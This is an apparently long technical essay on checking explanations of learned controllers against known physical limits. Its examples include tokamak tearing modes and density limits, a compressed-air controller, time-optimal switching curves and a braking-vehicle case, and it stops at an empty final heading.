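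The background for the analysis was the 11 experimental shots, so a positive Shapley value for temperature means that temperature raised the predicted risk above the average for that session. Farre-Kaga and colleagues chose this background to compare the shots in detail. They explain that overall pressure was similar in all of them and so would matter little, but that its effect would be overwhelming against a background of typical DIII-D shots. They also attribute the small values for the magnetic profiles to how little those profiles varied. An operator who read these small values as a general finding might wrongly conclude that the magnetic profiles hardly matter.

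They tested the uncertainty by resampling the background 100 times and found mostly small errors. This measures how much the Shapley values depend on the particular sample from those 11 shots, but not how much they would change with a background from other experiments.

The seven profiles are also strongly correlated. For example, pressure is the product of temperature and density, yet all three were inputs. If the program replaces the temperature but not the pressure or density, the network receives inputs that describe a plasma that cannot exist. Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations complicate the analysis and recommend removing such inputs in future.

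In the reference shot, the electron temperature's contribution to the predicted risk rose by 0.15 between 1,600 ms and 2,640 ms, just before the mode began. The contribution of rotation fell by 0.10. These changes support the claim that temperature was the main reason the second network's prediction rose. Farre-Kaga and colleagues go further and conclude that high temperature at the centre was the main cause of the mode. To show that it caused the mode, they would have had to change the temperature while keeping the other profiles as nearly constant as possible.

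The study is also inconsistent about rotation. The abstract says that central electron temperature and "rotation peaking" (faster rotation at the centre than at the edge) play the primary role in stability. But in an appendix that compares the centre with the edge directly, the difference in rotation is not a significant feature. AIP's *Peering inside the machine learning black box for fusion experiments* (2026), a news summary from the journal's publisher, repeats the abstract's claim. In a May 2026 talk, *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein claimed a direct connection between stability and the shapes of the temperature, rotation and safety-factor profiles (the safety factor describes how the field lines twist). The talk may draw on newer work, but in the paper the safety-factor profile had little influence on the reference shot.

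Other claims became more cautious between versions. In the preprint of *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) wrote that the analysis "validated" accepted physics, which they changed to "agrees with" in the journal version. The preprint also described the risk as rising linearly with central electron temperature and exponentially with ion temperature. The journal version instead fits exponentials to both, with growth rates of 0.58 per kiloelectronvolt for electron temperature and 0.82 for ion temperature, so the risk still rises faster with ion temperature.

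### Agreement without a validated criterion

The classical criterion for tearing modes, $\Delta'$ ("delta prime"), measures whether the magnetic field would release energy by tearing, and a positive value indicates instability. Farre-Kaga and colleagues say that experiments have not validated this approach. A more elaborate theory, the modified Rutherford equation, gives the growth rate of an island once a large enough "seed" has formed, but its free parameters make it hard to use for prediction.

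The group had tried to fill this gap in *Tearing mode avoidance using reinforcement learning and classical delta prime stability analysis*, where Rothstein, Seo and colleagues calculated $\Delta'$ for a large database of DIII-D shots to see whether it predicted tearing modes. In the abstract, they propose $\Delta'$ as a metric for real-time control but give no figure for how well it predicted the modes. Slides from the MIT Plasma Science & Fusion Center (2025) attribute the difficulty of predicting tearing modes to several coupled, chaotic mechanisms and to the plasma's sensitivity to gradients. Gradients are also a problem for Shapley values, which Farre-Kaga and colleagues could calculate only for the height of a profile at each point, not for its slope.

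*Avoiding m/n=2/1 neoclassical tearing modes via machine learning-based gas flow controller* reports an empirical threshold for another type of DIII-D plasma, in which modes typically begin when the rotation frequencies of two magnetic surfaces differ by less than 0.8 kHz. One of these surfaces is where the safety factor equals 1. Operators usually design the type of plasma used in the 11-shot experiment to keep the safety factor above 1 everywhere, so it would have no such surface, and the threshold could not serve as a test.

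The Shapley analysis therefore had no established boundary to match, unlike an explanation that concerns the tokamak density limit. Farre-Kaga and colleagues instead compared the directions of effects with accepted physics. As expected, higher electron temperature at the centre raised the predicted risk, and rotation there usually lowered it. This is mild evidence that the second network learned something physical. But an effect has only two possible directions, so a poor explanation can get several right by luck. Matching a direction also does not show at what temperature the plasma becomes unstable.

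Without a criterion, it is also hard to tell a discovery from an error. Farre-Kaga and colleagues present the faster rise with ion temperature as a new observation about plasmas, but it could equally be an artefact of the network, the correlated inputs or the 11 shots. They do make one testable proposal, which is to aim the neutral beams that heat the ions off-centre, because higher ion temperature away from the centre lowered the predicted risk. If tearing modes then became rarer in otherwise similar shots, this would be far stronger evidence for the physical claim than another set of Shapley values.

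Shapley values can also be compared between networks. In *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) adapted a disruption predictor from the Chinese tokamak J-TEXT to a larger one, EAST, using only a few EAST shots. They report that what the adapted predictor had learned resembled what a model trained on much more EAST data had learned. This suggests that the transfer worked, but both models could still share a mistake.

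### A compressed-air controller explained in three ways

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains a controller for a factory's compressed-air system. This time the network chose the actions itself, and the explanations covered that network and versions of it for simpler or slightly different set-ups. The factory had three 30 kW compressors, about 5 m³ of storage and an upper pressure limit of 8 bar. The network's inputs were the pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current level.

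Bezold and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator based on the ideal gas law, using two weeks of factory measurements. The reward penalized electricity cost, excess pressure and frequent switching. The printed formula has no penalty for low pressure, so a controller could get the maximum reward by leaving every compressor off. The trained network did not do this, which suggests that the printed formula is incomplete.

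The first of their three methods was input perturbation. They held the pressure at a fixed value between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, increased the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and plotted the network's output. They expected the network to supply more air when demand rose, and it did at the lower pressures. The curve was smooth with one compressor but had jumps with three, which they interpret as additional compressors switching on.

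The second method calculated how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and averaged the absolute value of this gradient over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest average gradient, but the ranking depends partly on the scale of the inputs. Normalised pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast ran from 0 to 1. If the output changed equally over both ranges, the gradient for pressure would still be about 1.7 times as large.

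They then calculated Shapley values for 120 states against a background of 1,024 random ones. Pressure again ranked first, usually followed by the next forecast value. In one three-compressor version, the Shapley values ranked one compressor's level above the forecast, while the gradients ranked it below.

Agreement between the rankings is some evidence that pressure dominates the network's decisions, but weak evidence of safety. Both rankings use absolute values, so a dangerous controller that raised its output as pressure rose could receive the same scores as one that lowered it. The plots of individual Shapley values do show the direction of the effect. Low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down, as an engineer would want. Bezold and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined all nine combinations of minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with low, medium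 and high demand.

One result is harder to reconcile with this. In a test that varied pressure over time at constant demand, pressure's contribution stayed positive. That could be correct if the pressure never rose high enough to make the contribution negative, but Bezold and colleagues do not discuss it. The network also has a memory unit, so its response may depend on earlier states, which tests of one state at a time do not capture.

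For comparison, Bezold and colleagues calculated Shapley values for a network after only five rounds of training. The level of one compressor now ranked first, ahead of pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that explanations are informative only for a reasonably good controller. This confuses the explanation with the controller, because the ranking may have accurately described a bad network, and an assessor would want to see it. The comparison supports their method, because it shows that Shapley values can look physically wrong when the network is poor.

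Bezold and colleagues judged physical plausibility by looking at the plots, without stating in advance what result would count as a failure. The evidence that the controller respected the 8-bar limit came from a simulation rather than from the plots. In that simulation, which used the recorded demand of one representative day, the pressure stayed below the limit and the controller used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller.

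The equation in the simulator could have been used to make the perturbation test stricter. If $\Delta V$ is the surplus air supplied in one time step, the pressure $p$ in a store of volume $V$ rises by $p\,\Delta V/V$. At 7.9 bar, a rise of 0.1 bar in a 5-second step corresponds to a surplus of 0.063 m³, or about 0.013 m³ per second. If the forecast is accurate, any point on the 7.9-bar curve where supply exceeds demand by more than this would take the pressure over the limit within one step. At 8.1 bar, supply has to be below demand to bring the pressure back down. Drawing these two lines on the plots would have given the test a clear criterion for failure, instead of leaving readers to judge the curves by eye.

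## Where known limits come from and how reliable they are

The compressed-air controller has two limits: a pressure ceiling of 8 bar, which someone chose, and the surplus of air that would take the pressure past that ceiling, which follows from the gas law. Comparing a controller with either limit is only as informative as the limit is accurate. Known limits come from four main sources, which tend to fail in different ways.

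| Source of the limit | What it assumes | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution of a simplified model | The model includes everything important | Unsafe if it omits delays, cautious if it omits friction that helps the plant stop |
| Computed reachable set | The model and the stated bounds on disturbances are correct | Cautious if the program encloses every possible state, either way if it only approximates them |
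| Empirical scaling | New conditions resemble the old measurements | Either way, especially outside the range of the measurements |
| Margin set by rule | The people who set the rule foresaw how others would use it | Usually cautious, because they add a reserve on purpose |

A rule can still be unsafe outside the conditions it was meant for. Drivers learn to keep a two-second gap behind moving traffic, but above 18 m/s that gap is too short to stop for a stationary obstacle.

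A reachable set contains every state that a plant can reach from given starting states. Programs often compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the real one. If the larger set contains no forbidden states, neither does the real set, but if it does contain some, they may lie outside the real set. Suppose a mass starts between 2.5 and 3 m with a speed between −0.25 and 0.25 m/s, and a controller stops it within one second. It ends at rest between 2.375 and 3.125 m. A crude program that treats the force as independent of the speed would put it anywhere from 2.125 to 3.375 m, at up to 0.5 m/s.

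Tighter sets take more computing. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) compares methods on a similar mass steered by a small network. The new method gave considerably tighter sets over long horizons but took about 10 s, compared with 1 to 6 s for the others. Like proved safe regions, these sets describe one closed loop. To get a known limit, an engineer has to compute the set for the plant alone, allowing any action the actuators can produce.

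### An exact switching curve

Suppose a unit mass with position $x$ and velocity $v$ slides without friction, and a force $u$ between −1 and 1 has to bring it to rest at $x = 0$ as quickly as possible. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) states the solution as a theorem, and the derivation is short.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every optimal control must satisfy, introduces two auxiliary quantities, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

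$$\dot p_1 = 0, \qquad \dot p_2 = -p_1, \qquad u = -\operatorname{sgn}(p_2).$$

Since $p_1$ is constant, $p_2$ changes at a constant rate and crosses zero at most once. The best force is therefore always at full strength and reverses at most once.

The last stretch has to end at rest at the origin. If the mass is moving right, the force there is −1, and the mass covers $v^2/2$ before it stops, so this stretch must begin at $x = -v^2/2$. If the mass is moving left, it must begin at $x = v^2/2$. One formula covers both cases:

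$$x = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,v|v|.$$

To the left of this curve the best force is 1, and to the right it is −1. A mass that starts at rest at $x = -2$ accelerates until $x = -1$, where $v = 1.41$, then brakes and arrives after a total of 2.83 units of time. For positive speeds, the curve is the braking vehicle's stopping limit with $b = 1$ and no delay.

The curve is exact only for this model. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) covers a mass with viscous damping, a drag proportional to speed, which turns the parabola into a logarithmic curve. With a damping coefficient $\beta$, the stopping distance becomes

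$$\frac{v}{\beta} - \frac{1}{\beta^2}\ln(1 + \beta v).$$

At $v = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this stopping distance is 1.23. The frictionless curve gives 2, which is too cautious. But if the braking force takes half a unit of time to build up from zero, the mass needs about 2.5 to stop, and the frictionless curve is unsafe. Exact solutions are harder to find for such actuators. According to *Time-Optimal Switching Surfaces for Triple Integrator under Full Box Constraints* (2026), there is still no complete and efficient solution when the acceleration can change only at a limited rate, especially if the limits differ by direction.

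A learned controller trained for another objective should not match the curve. Suppose its cost is the integral of $x^2 + u^2$ over time, with no separate penalty for taking longer. The formulas for the parking vehicle then give $u = -x - 1.41v$, limited to ±1, so the controller begins to brake on the straight line $x = -1.41v$. At $v = 1$ it begins 1.41 before the mark, although the mass needs only 0.5 to stop. This is not a fault, because the controller is meant to save effort. At $v = 4$ it begins only 5.7 before the mark, but the mass needs 8 to stop, so it will overshoot. Braking before the curve may therefore reflect a different objective, but a controller that brakes after it will overshoot whatever its objective.

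Even controllers trained for speed can deviate from the switching curve. In the task used in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), the controller loses one point per time step until position and velocity are both within 0.1 of zero. The mass doesn't have to stop exactly at the origin, so the best switching point moves slightly. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* notes that a controller may not brake at all if only reaching the goal counts.

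The network's form also causes a mismatch. In *An Actor Critic Method for Free Terminal Time Optimal Control* (2022), the controller's output is continuous, so the force changes steeply but smoothly near the curve instead of jumping. *Time-optimal neural feedback control of nilpotent systems as a binary classification problem* (2025) treats the choice between the two forces as a classification. The trained network's confidence is lowest near the curve, where accuracy matters most because every optimal path eventually follows the curve to the origin. An engineer should therefore expect a narrow band of switching points and decide how wide it may be.

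### Checking a reduced model against the full one

Real plants often have too many states for an exact solution, so engineers derive a smaller model and calculate from that. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, did this for a machine built by the Chinese company ENN. Its tall plasma is vertically unstable, so any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless a coil pushes the plasma back. Of 251 recent shots, 95 ended in disruptions, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the identified causes.

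Xing and colleagues compared a learned controller with an LQR and with the machine's existing controller. Their full model has 386 states, including the currents in the coils, metal plates, vessel and plasma. For the LQR they reduced it to two, the plasma's height and vertical speed. They kept the growth rate $\gamma$ of the unstable motion, replaced all the stable motions with one that decays at rate $p$, and fitted the gain $k$ from coil voltage to height:

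$$G(s) = \frac{k}{(s-\gamma)(s+p)}.$$

This small model has an exact limit of its own. If the voltage cannot exceed $V_{\max}$, a plasma momentarily at rest at height $Z$ is recoverable only if

$$|Z| < \frac{|k|\,V_{\max}}{\gamma\,p}.$$

Beyond that height no controller can bring it back, and doubling the growth rate halves the limit. A delay in the measurements or the power supply would lower the limit further, so the formula gives an unsafely high limit if the engineer ignores delays.

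Xing and colleagues checked the reduction in two ways. They ranked the directions of the stable part by their Hankel singular values, as Moon did for hidden units, and the directions they discarded accounted for about 5.8% of the total of those values. They also applied a one-volt step to both models and compared the movements. Both checks used the plasma at one moment, 400 ms into shot 17567.

The LQR then performed poorly in a simulation of a different shot, 16235. It never stayed within 5 mm of the target for 20 ms, but it settled after 79 ms once they added integral action, which builds up a correction for as long as an error persists. They attribute the original failure to a mismatch between model and plant. This explanation is only partly convincing because the test moved the target to 50 mm off centre. Holding an unstable plasma there generally takes a constant voltage, which an LQR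 without integral action supplies only while some error remains, so it could have missed the target even with a perfect model.

Agreement between the reduced and full models also can't show that the full model matches the machine. To reproduce two recorded shots, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the simulated height by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other, and add measurement noise. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in shot 17567 tended to make large excursions or escape control. A reduced model could match the full one perfectly and still have an error of this size.

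The plant also changes during a shot. On the real machine, the learned controller kept the plasma near the centre while the current was steady, but the plasma drifted and oscillated more when the current fell. A height limit calculated at 400 ms could also be out of date by the time the current falls.

The study also includes a limit set by rule, which ended training runs whenever the plasma was 5 cm from the centre. The plasma can still be brought back from that distance. In the later simulations Xing and colleagues asked the controllers to hold the plasma at 5 cm, and the existing controller often leaves oscillations of about that size on the machine. An explanation implying that the learned controller acts to keep the plasma within 5 cm would match the training rule without showing how far the plasma can safely move.

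### The tokamak density limit

Nobody has an exact solution for the density limit, the most widely used limit in tokamak operation. Fusion power rises with the square of the plasma's density, so 10% more density gives 21% more power, and operators want to run as densely as they can. But the temperature at the plasma's edge can collapse as the edge becomes denser and cooler. A plasma in H-mode (high confinement) then falls back to L-mode (low confinement). In L-mode, another collapse squeezes the current into a narrow channel, which becomes unstable and ends in a disruption.

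The usual estimate of the limit is a formula that Martin Greenwald and colleagues fitted to experiments in 1988:

$$n_G = \frac{I}{\pi a^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the plasma current in millions of amperes, $a$ is the minor radius (half the width of the plasma's cross-section) in metres, and $n_G$ is the highest average density along a line through the plasma, in units of $10^{20}$ particles per cubic metre. For ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, a current of 15 million amperes and a minor radius of 2 m give $n_G = 15/(4\pi) \approx 1.19$, or about $1.19 \times 10^{20}$ particles per cubic metre.

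The formula uses only two numbers, which operators know before the shot. It doesn't include temperature, heating power or wall condition. *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit* (Maris, Rea and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula began as an approximate upper bound and was never meant to predict individual instabilities. Experiments have deviated from it by 50% or more.

They looked for a better predictor in data from five machines: Alcator C-Mod, ASDEX Upgrade, DIII-D, JET and TCV. The data contained 4,359 stable discharges (shots) and 325 density-limit events, 82 of which began in H-mode and 243 in L-mode. They labelled the period leading up to each event and used a linear support vector machine, which finds the straight boundary that best separates two groups. A straight boundary on logarithmic axes is a power law, which people can read.

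The program first selected edge collisionality, $\nu_*$, a measure of how often particles at the edge collide, which rises with density and falls steeply with temperature. It then added $\beta$, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic field's, and after that the edge safety factor $q_*$. Adding more variables, including two related to radiation, did not improve the predictions. Theorists had already proposed that heat loss should increase sharply when the product $\nu_*\beta q_*$ passes a threshold, so Maris and colleagues tested that product directly.

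| | Greenwald | $\nu_*\beta q_*$ |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 27.0% | 16.6% |
| False alarms at 90% detection | 22.2% | 8.6% |

AUC is another name for AUROC. The 95% detection rate is a limit set by rule, since ITER requires it for predicting a sudden loss of the plasma's heat. If these rates held for the whole database, Greenwald's formula would raise about 1,180 false alarms and the new limit about 720, and each would miss about 16 real events. The new limit is clearly better, but it would still interrupt one stable shot in six.

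False-alarm rates also depend on which shots the test includes. *Correlation of the L-mode density limit with edge collisionality* (Maris, Rea and colleagues, 2024) tested Greenwald's formula on L-mode events only. At 95% detection, the formula raised false alarms in about 46% of stable shots in one test set, but the same formula did so in only 14% when the data were restricted to shots with edge measurements. An assessor given a single error rate for a limit should therefore ask which machines and plasmas it came from.

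### Why ITER looks both close to the limit and far from it

ITER's designers plan to run at 0.85 of the Greenwald density. Present machines have had many density-limit events at or below that fraction, so ITER looks close to trouble. By the collisionality measure, it looks far away. If we leave out the plasma's size and shape, the relation that Maris and colleagues derive between the two is

$$\nu_*\beta q_* \propto \frac{(n/n_G)^2}{T},$$

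where $n$ and $T$ are the density and temperature at the edge. ITER's edge should reach about 6 keV. With the same density and current, an edge at 60 eV would have a value 100 times as high. Greenwald's formula treats the two plasmas alike because it has no temperature in it. In the new scaling, the highest safe density rises with the square root of the edge temperature.

Maris and colleagues conclude that ITER and several planned reactors may be able to run at higher densities than expected, but they advise caution in extrapolating to reactors. The largest machine in their data has a major radius (the distance from the centre of the doughnut-shaped machine to the middle of the plasma) of 2.9 m, compared with 6.2 m for ITER. They also assumed pure deuterium and averaged the edge measurements over a region instead of taking them at the plasma's boundary, where the theory applies.

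The margin also depends on the edge staying hot. The 2024 study by Maris and colleagues suggests that reactors may need to monitor collisionality only while the current is rising or falling, because fusion heating keeps it very low in between. But the 2026 study left out those phases, so the new threshold has the least support during the phases when ITER may most need it. A falling edge temperature is also part of the collapse itself, so the new measure may be accurate partly because it detects collapses that have already begun. That is useful for an alarm but less useful for choosing a safe density in advance.

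Other studies also suggest that Greenwald's formula errs in both directions. In *First-principles density limit scaling in tokamaks based on edge turbulent transport*, Giacomin, Pau and colleagues (2022) used turbulence physics to derive a limit that rises roughly with the square root of the heating power. For ITER it gives $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ per cubic metre, twice Greenwald's value. For Alcator C-Mod it gives $5 \times 10^{20}$, which is about half of Greenwald's value and agrees with the highest density the machine had reached. The derivation is not entirely from first principles, because Giacomin and colleagues fitted its overall constant to data from three tokamaks.

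On the Chinese tokamak EAST, the density limit changed with how operators started the plasma. *Validation of plasma-wall self-organization theory by high density limits achieved on EAST* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports densities of 1.3 to 1.65 times the Greenwald density in shots started with microwave heating and extra gas, compared with EAST's usual 0.8 to 1.2. The exact excess is uncertain because the paper gives about 1.5 for its reference shot, but the tabulated density, with the stated current of 250,000 amperes and radius of 0.45 m, gives about 1.3. Two shots with the same settings also reached different limits, $5.2$ and $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ per cubic metre. The paper attributes the difference to a cleaner wall in the later shot, a factor that neither Greenwald's formula nor $\nu_*\beta q_*$ includes.

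*EAST Tokamak Experiments Exceed Plasma Density Limit* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026) describes the result as stable operation well beyond conventional limits. Liu and colleagues tabulate the peak densities just before the plasma collapsed, which show where the limit was in those shots, not a density that EAST could sustain indefinitely. They also kept the current low to protect the machine and have not yet tested the method at higher currents.

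An edge limit may not cover every disruption either. *Discovery of Density Limit Disruption Induced by Core-localized Alfvénic Ion Temperature Gradient* (2026) attributes density-limit disruptions to an instability in the plasma's core.

### When an explanation and a limit disagree

Suppose a learned controller adds gas to a tokamak, and a readable model used to explain it implies that the controller stops adding gas at 1.3 times the Greenwald density. The explanation could be wrong about the controller, the controller could be dangerous, or Greenwald's formula could give the wrong limit for this plasma, and more than one of these could be true.

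The explanation is the easiest to check. The engineer feeds measurements from the disputed region to the controller itself, while it is disconnected from the machine, and records its commands. If the controller stops adding gas at 0.9 times the Greenwald density, the explanation is wrong, but she still has to compare that density with the limit.

If the controller really continues to 1.3, she has to check the limit using evidence that doesn't come from the controller. Operators can raise the density with an ordinary controller, under the same heating and wall conditions, and record the density at which the edge temperature begins to collapse. If this happens at 1.1, the learned controller is at fault. If the plasma remains stable up to 1.5, the formula was too cautious for these conditions, and stopping at 1.3 may be reasonable. Even then, she can justify revising the limit only for plasmas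 like those tested.

On ITER such a test could damage the machine, so engineers would have to rely on calculation and on other limits. If a controller exceeds the Greenwald density but stays far below the collisionality threshold, engineers have reason to examine Greenwald's formula. If it crosses both limits, the controller is more likely to be at fault. But the two limits are not fully independent, because the collisionality measure contains the Greenwald fraction and both come from experiments on present machines.

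For an exact solution, she would check the assumptions instead. If a controller for the sliding mass brakes later than the switching curve and still stops in time, the mass probably has friction missing from the model. If it brakes earlier, she should find out what objective it was trained for before calling the difference an error. For a reduced model, she would repeat the calculation at the disputed state using the full model, then compare both results with measurements from the machine.

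When a controller's result conflicts with a known limit, the company that built the controller has an incentive to argue that the limit is wrong, and it can usually find some assumption behind the limit that doesn't quite hold. An assessor should accept a revised limit only if the new evidence would have justified the revision without the controller's result.

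## How to compare an explanation with a known limit

The researchers who explained the compressed-air controller had a pressure ceiling and the gas law available, but they judged their plots by eye. An agreement check replaces that judgement with a comparison that can fail. It has five steps, in this order:

1. Write down the limit, the range of conditions and the tolerance.
2. Extract the boundary from the explanation.
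3. Find the same boundary on the controller itself.
4. Measure the signed error along the boundary.
5. Repeat the comparison in conditions that nobody used to fit the explanation.

Suppose an engineer has trained a new network for the constructed braking vehicle and fitted a substitute formula to its decisions at 10, 20 and 30 m/s. The formula is "brake when $d < 0.60v + 0.080v^2$".

### Fixing the limit and the tolerance

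The engineer writes down the limit, $d^*(v) = 0.5v + v^2/12$, and the speeds it has to cover, up to 30 m/s. She counts the rule as failing if it brakes late at any of these speeds, or more than 5 m early. She allows some early braking because it only makes the ride worse, while late braking causes a collision.

The limit is itself uncertain. If brake tests put the deceleration between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s², the limit at 30 m/s lies between 88.8 and 91.3 m, and a cautious engineer would compare the rule with 91.3 m. She has to choose that value before she sees the result, because afterwards she could excuse almost any disagreement by calling the limit approximate.

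*Controlling Defects and Probing Dynamics in Active Nematics with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned controller with an estimated limit on what any controller could achieve. An active nematic is a fluid of aligned, self-driven particles, and its defects are points where the alignment breaks down. The researchers trained the controller to move a defect to a goal in the shortest time, then compared the defect's path with an estimated boundary of the positions any controller could reach. At two of the times they checked, the defect was slightly outside the boundary, which should be impossible. They attribute this to the estimate, which came from 10,000 random control steps, while the controller had trained for at least 100,000. This is plausible because random samples rarely include the most extreme sequences. Reporting an estimate of the boundary's sampling error would have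 settled whether the overshoots were too large for this explanation.

*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a study of flow control, is a good example of deciding on a comparison before running it. The researchers had audited two learned models of a flow and accepted only one. Before fitting a control law to the rejected model, they set out the comparison in a written protocol. They used the same 72 states and settings for both models. In eight new starting conditions, the law from the accepted model lowered the quantity it was meant to reduce by 16.04%, while the law from the rejected model raised it by 18.04%. If both laws had worked equally well, the audit would have looked pointless. The results barely varied between starting conditions, but they concern only one pair of models.

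### Extracting a boundary from Shapley values

A formula such as the engineer's already states its boundary. Shapley values don't, because they divide credit for the output in one state at a time. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, proposed a way to get a boundary out of them, later called SILVER. It looks for points where the preferred action changes:

1. Run the trained controller and record the states it reaches.
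2. Calculate the Shapley value of every input in each state, and treat these values as the coordinates of a point. For the braking network, each point has two coordinates, the credit to gap and the credit to speed.
3. Sort the points into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. Find points equally far from two cluster centres, where neither action should be preferred.
5. Look up the recorded states that belong to those points, and fit a straight boundary through them by linear regression.

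The fourth step is the doubtful one. (As printed, its formula would select a point deep inside one cluster, so Li and colleagues presumably meant the absolute difference between the two distances.) Shapley values add up to the output minus its average. If a network outputs only 1 for braking and 0 for not braking, the sum can take only two values. The braking states then lie on one line and the others on a parallel line, with no states in between. Li and colleagues prove a version of this result, that every state's point is equally far from the boundary surface. That distance therefore can't distinguish a vehicle about to brake from one with 100 m to spare. The difficulty is smaller for controllers that output probabilities, which change gradually.

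Fitting a straight line can also make a network that respects the limit appear to brake too late. Suppose a network brakes exactly at $d^*(v)$, and the recovered states are spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. A linear regression would estimate its braking gap at 30 m/s as 77.5 m, so the network would appear to brake 12.5 m too late. Adding $v^2$ as an input would remove this error.

Li and colleagues tested SILVER on two standard problems. In the first, balancing a pole on a cart, the rules extracted from each of three networks earned the maximum return in all 10 runs. A rule that fails in one run out of five would also succeed in all 10 about one time in nine. In the second, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth because its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. The rules push the car left if an expression in its position $x$ and velocity $v$ is positive, and right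 otherwise.

| Training algorithm | Extracted expression |
|---|---|
| DQN | $0.013x - v + 0.0033$ |
| PPO | $0.35x - v - 0.3$ |
| A2C | $0.003x - v - 0.12$ |

The first rule pushes the car in roughly the direction it is already moving, which is the right strategy. In the standard version of this problem, the position stays between −1.2 and 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07. Within those bounds, the other two expressions are never positive, so they would always push the car right and it would never get out of the valley.

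Yet Li and colleagues report that these two rules outperformed the networks they came from. Most likely, the networks received rescaled inputs, so the printed formulas are in different units. Whatever the reason, comparing the rules with the basic physics of the task reveals a problem that the average returns did not. A rule that outperforms its network also can't describe that network fully faithfully.

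### Finding the boundary on the controller

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video games with more than two actions. A state can then lie near several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action the controller would choose. The researchers therefore gave each recovered state to the controller and recorded the action it chose.

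This guarantees a correct label for the state, but doesn't show that the state is on a boundary. For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues had one boundary point for each pair of the nine actions. That gave them 36 points in a space of 16 features, which is very few for locating so many boundaries.

For the braking network, the engineer can find the boundary directly. At 20 m/s she tries a gap of 60 m, where the network doesn't brake, and one of 30 m, where it does. She then tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. Nine halvings locate the change to within 0.1 m. She should first scan the whole range coarsely, because halving would miss a second change, such as a band of gaps where the network releases the brakes again.

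Researchers commonly check explanations of reinforcement-learning controllers in another way, by removing the inputs or moments labeled critical in the explanation and seeing whether performance drops (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This test could confirm that the braking network needs the gap sensor, but not that it brakes at 44 m.

The engineer needs this step even when the rule looks perfect. At 30 m/s the rule gives 90 m, which is exactly the limit. If the network actually switches at 89.2 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.1 m/s. The rule's margin over the limit must therefore be at least as large as its error in describing the network. If that error can reach 0.5 m, the margin is large enough only at speeds between 6.3 and 23.7 m/s.

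Once an engineer has measured the network's braking gap at every speed, that measurement is better evidence about safety than the rule. The rule is more useful for controllers with many inputs, where nobody can search every combination, because the engineer can use it to decide where to look for the boundary.

### Measuring signed error and trying new conditions

The signed error is the rule's braking gap minus the limit, so positive values are early and negative values late. For this rule,

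$$e(v) = (0.60v + 0.080v^2) - \left(0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12}\right) = 0.10v - \frac{v^2}{300}.$$

| Speed | Rule | Known limit | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 14.0 m | 13.3 m | 0.67 m early |
| 20 m/s | 44.0 m | 43.3 m | 0.67 m early |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 90.0 m | 0 |
| 35 m/s | 119.0 m | 119.6 m | 0.58 m late |

The sign has to stay attached to each speed. Averaged over the four rows, the rule is 0.19 m early, which sounds safe.

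The engineer should measure agreement along the boundary, because most states away from it are easy to classify. Across all speeds up to 30 m/s and all gaps up to 200 m, the two-second rule and the known limit agree on whether to brake in 96% of states, even though the rule leads to collisions at high speed. Including gaps up to 400 m would raise the agreement to 98%, but the rule would be no safer.

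Some controllers also often operate near a boundary. In *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026), 48% of one controller's outputs for a set of on-off decisions were within one unit of the switching threshold, so a small error in the boundary would change many of those decisions.

The engineer's rule passes her test at speeds up to 30 m/s. But matching its coefficients to the stopping distance $v\tau + v^2/(2b)$ gives a delay of 0.60 s and a deceleration of $1/(2 \times 0.080) = 6.25$ m/s², while the vehicle has a delay of 0.5 s and can brake at only 6 m/s². The rule overestimates the delay, which alone would make the distance too long, and the deceleration, which alone would make it too short. These errors cancel at 30 m/s, so comparing the boundaries did not reveal them.

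Over this range of speeds, many pairs of coefficients produce almost the same curve, so a small fitting error can shift one coefficient while the other compensates. The implied deceleration is therefore not enough to conclude that the network has learned the wrong deceleration. It is more useful as a warning about higher speeds, where the quadratic term dominates.

Testing the rule at speeds the engineer didn't use for fitting shows whether that warning matters. At 5, 15 and 25 m/s, the rule is 0.42, 0.75 and 0.42 m early. At 35 m/s it is late, and a vehicle following it would hit the obstacle at 2.6 m/s. That speed is outside the operating domain, so the result doesn't violate the requirement, but it shows that the rule has no safety margin at the edge of the domain and that the agreement at 30 m/s doesn't justify raising the speed limit.

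### How much agreement is worth

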